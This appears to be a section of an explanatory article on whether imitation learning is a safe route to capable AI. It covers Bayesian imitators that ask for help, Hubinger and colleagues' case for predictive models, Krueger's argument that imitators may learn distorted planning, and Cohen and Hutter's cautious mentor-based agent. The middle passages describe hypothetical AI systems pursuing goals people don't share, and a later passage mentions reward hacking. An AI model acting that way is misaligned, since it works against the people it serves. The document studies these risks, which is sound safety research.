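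In a toy test, the imitator took over from a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It considered about half a million candidate policies. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or on about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit. But if all the candidates start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is too large to rule out anything in a run of that length.

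The guarantee holds only if the person's true policy is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues say is often unrealistic. The designer must also choose $\alpha$ well below a starting weight that nobody knows. The person and the environment must respond the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions, but the HG-DAgger research suggests that people steer worse when they are not in control. The guarantee also compares the imitator only with the person, so it does not rule out harm that the person was likely to cause.

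### Is imitating people a safe way to build capable AI?

Some researchers see imitation as a relatively safe route to capable AI because a good imitator does only what a person might do. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make a related case for language models that predict text. They argue that prediction is a simple goal, so it is easier to train a model that really pursues it. An engineer could then have the model predict the work of careful human researchers. Hubinger and colleagues call this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from such models.

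The AI researcher David Krueger disagrees in a post titled *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* People plan, so a flexible model that learns to predict their decisions may learn to plan too. It probably won't learn to plan in exactly the same way, and a slightly distorted version could pursue goals that people don't share. Krueger's example is a person who considers consequences only up to some point in the future, and an AI that learns to plan the same way but without that limit.

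For example, suppose a manager looks 12 months ahead and can choose between 20 points now and 1 point a month indefinitely. The manager takes the 20 points, because the monthly option yields only 12 within a year. A planner without a time limit would choose the monthly points. If the recorded decisions only had effects within a year, a model with the 12-month limit and a model without it would fit the record equally well, and the one without it may be simpler to describe. More records of the same kind would not show which model describes the manager.

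In this example, the Bayesian imitator would ask the manager if both planners were among its remaining candidates, because they disagree about the monthly payments. But an ordinary clone picks one way of fitting the data and acts on it. The Bayesian imitator could also go wrong if its candidates were all distorted versions of the manager that agreed with one another.

Krueger is uncertain how much the problem matters, noting that mistakes in copying may be fairly harmless and that engineers could choose models that can't plan. The experiments described so far suggest that such mistakes often don't give a policy harmful goals, since most of the failures came from incompetence, such as an arm that doesn't move or a car that never leaves a red light. But these policies performed short tasks that required little planning, so they are weak evidence about a much more capable imitator.

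An imitator that does only what a person might do can still do terrible things, because people sometimes do them. A system that makes a billion decisions will probably reproduce some that a person would make only once in a million. Hubinger and colleagues add that a language model may predict the output of other AI systems, including harmful ones, if it infers that an AI wrote the text it is continuing. They were unsure whether describing a model as a pure predictor is still accurate after further training with rewards.

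Copying gives even a perfect imitator no reliable way to discover a strategy that none of its demonstrators know, although it can work faster than they do, run in many copies, or average out their scattered mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues hope to get past this limit by having a model predict the result of a long research project, but the prediction has to remain accurate throughout the project.

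Outperforming the person being imitated usually means adding a reward, which brings back the risk of reward hacking. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) propose a cautious agent that considers the most plausible models of the world and chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. It lets a human mentor act when the mentor seems likely to do better. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, and that with high probability it won't be the first to cause any event from a class chosen in advance.

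The mentor in this scheme chooses an action instead of approving one that the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person may not recognize a dangerous sequence of actions, even one they would be very unlikely to carry out themselves. The guarantees require the agent's models to include the true world and the mentor's policy. They also don't correct a flawed reward, so a familiar kind of harm that earns a high reward could still happen. The general version of the scheme takes far too much computation to use.
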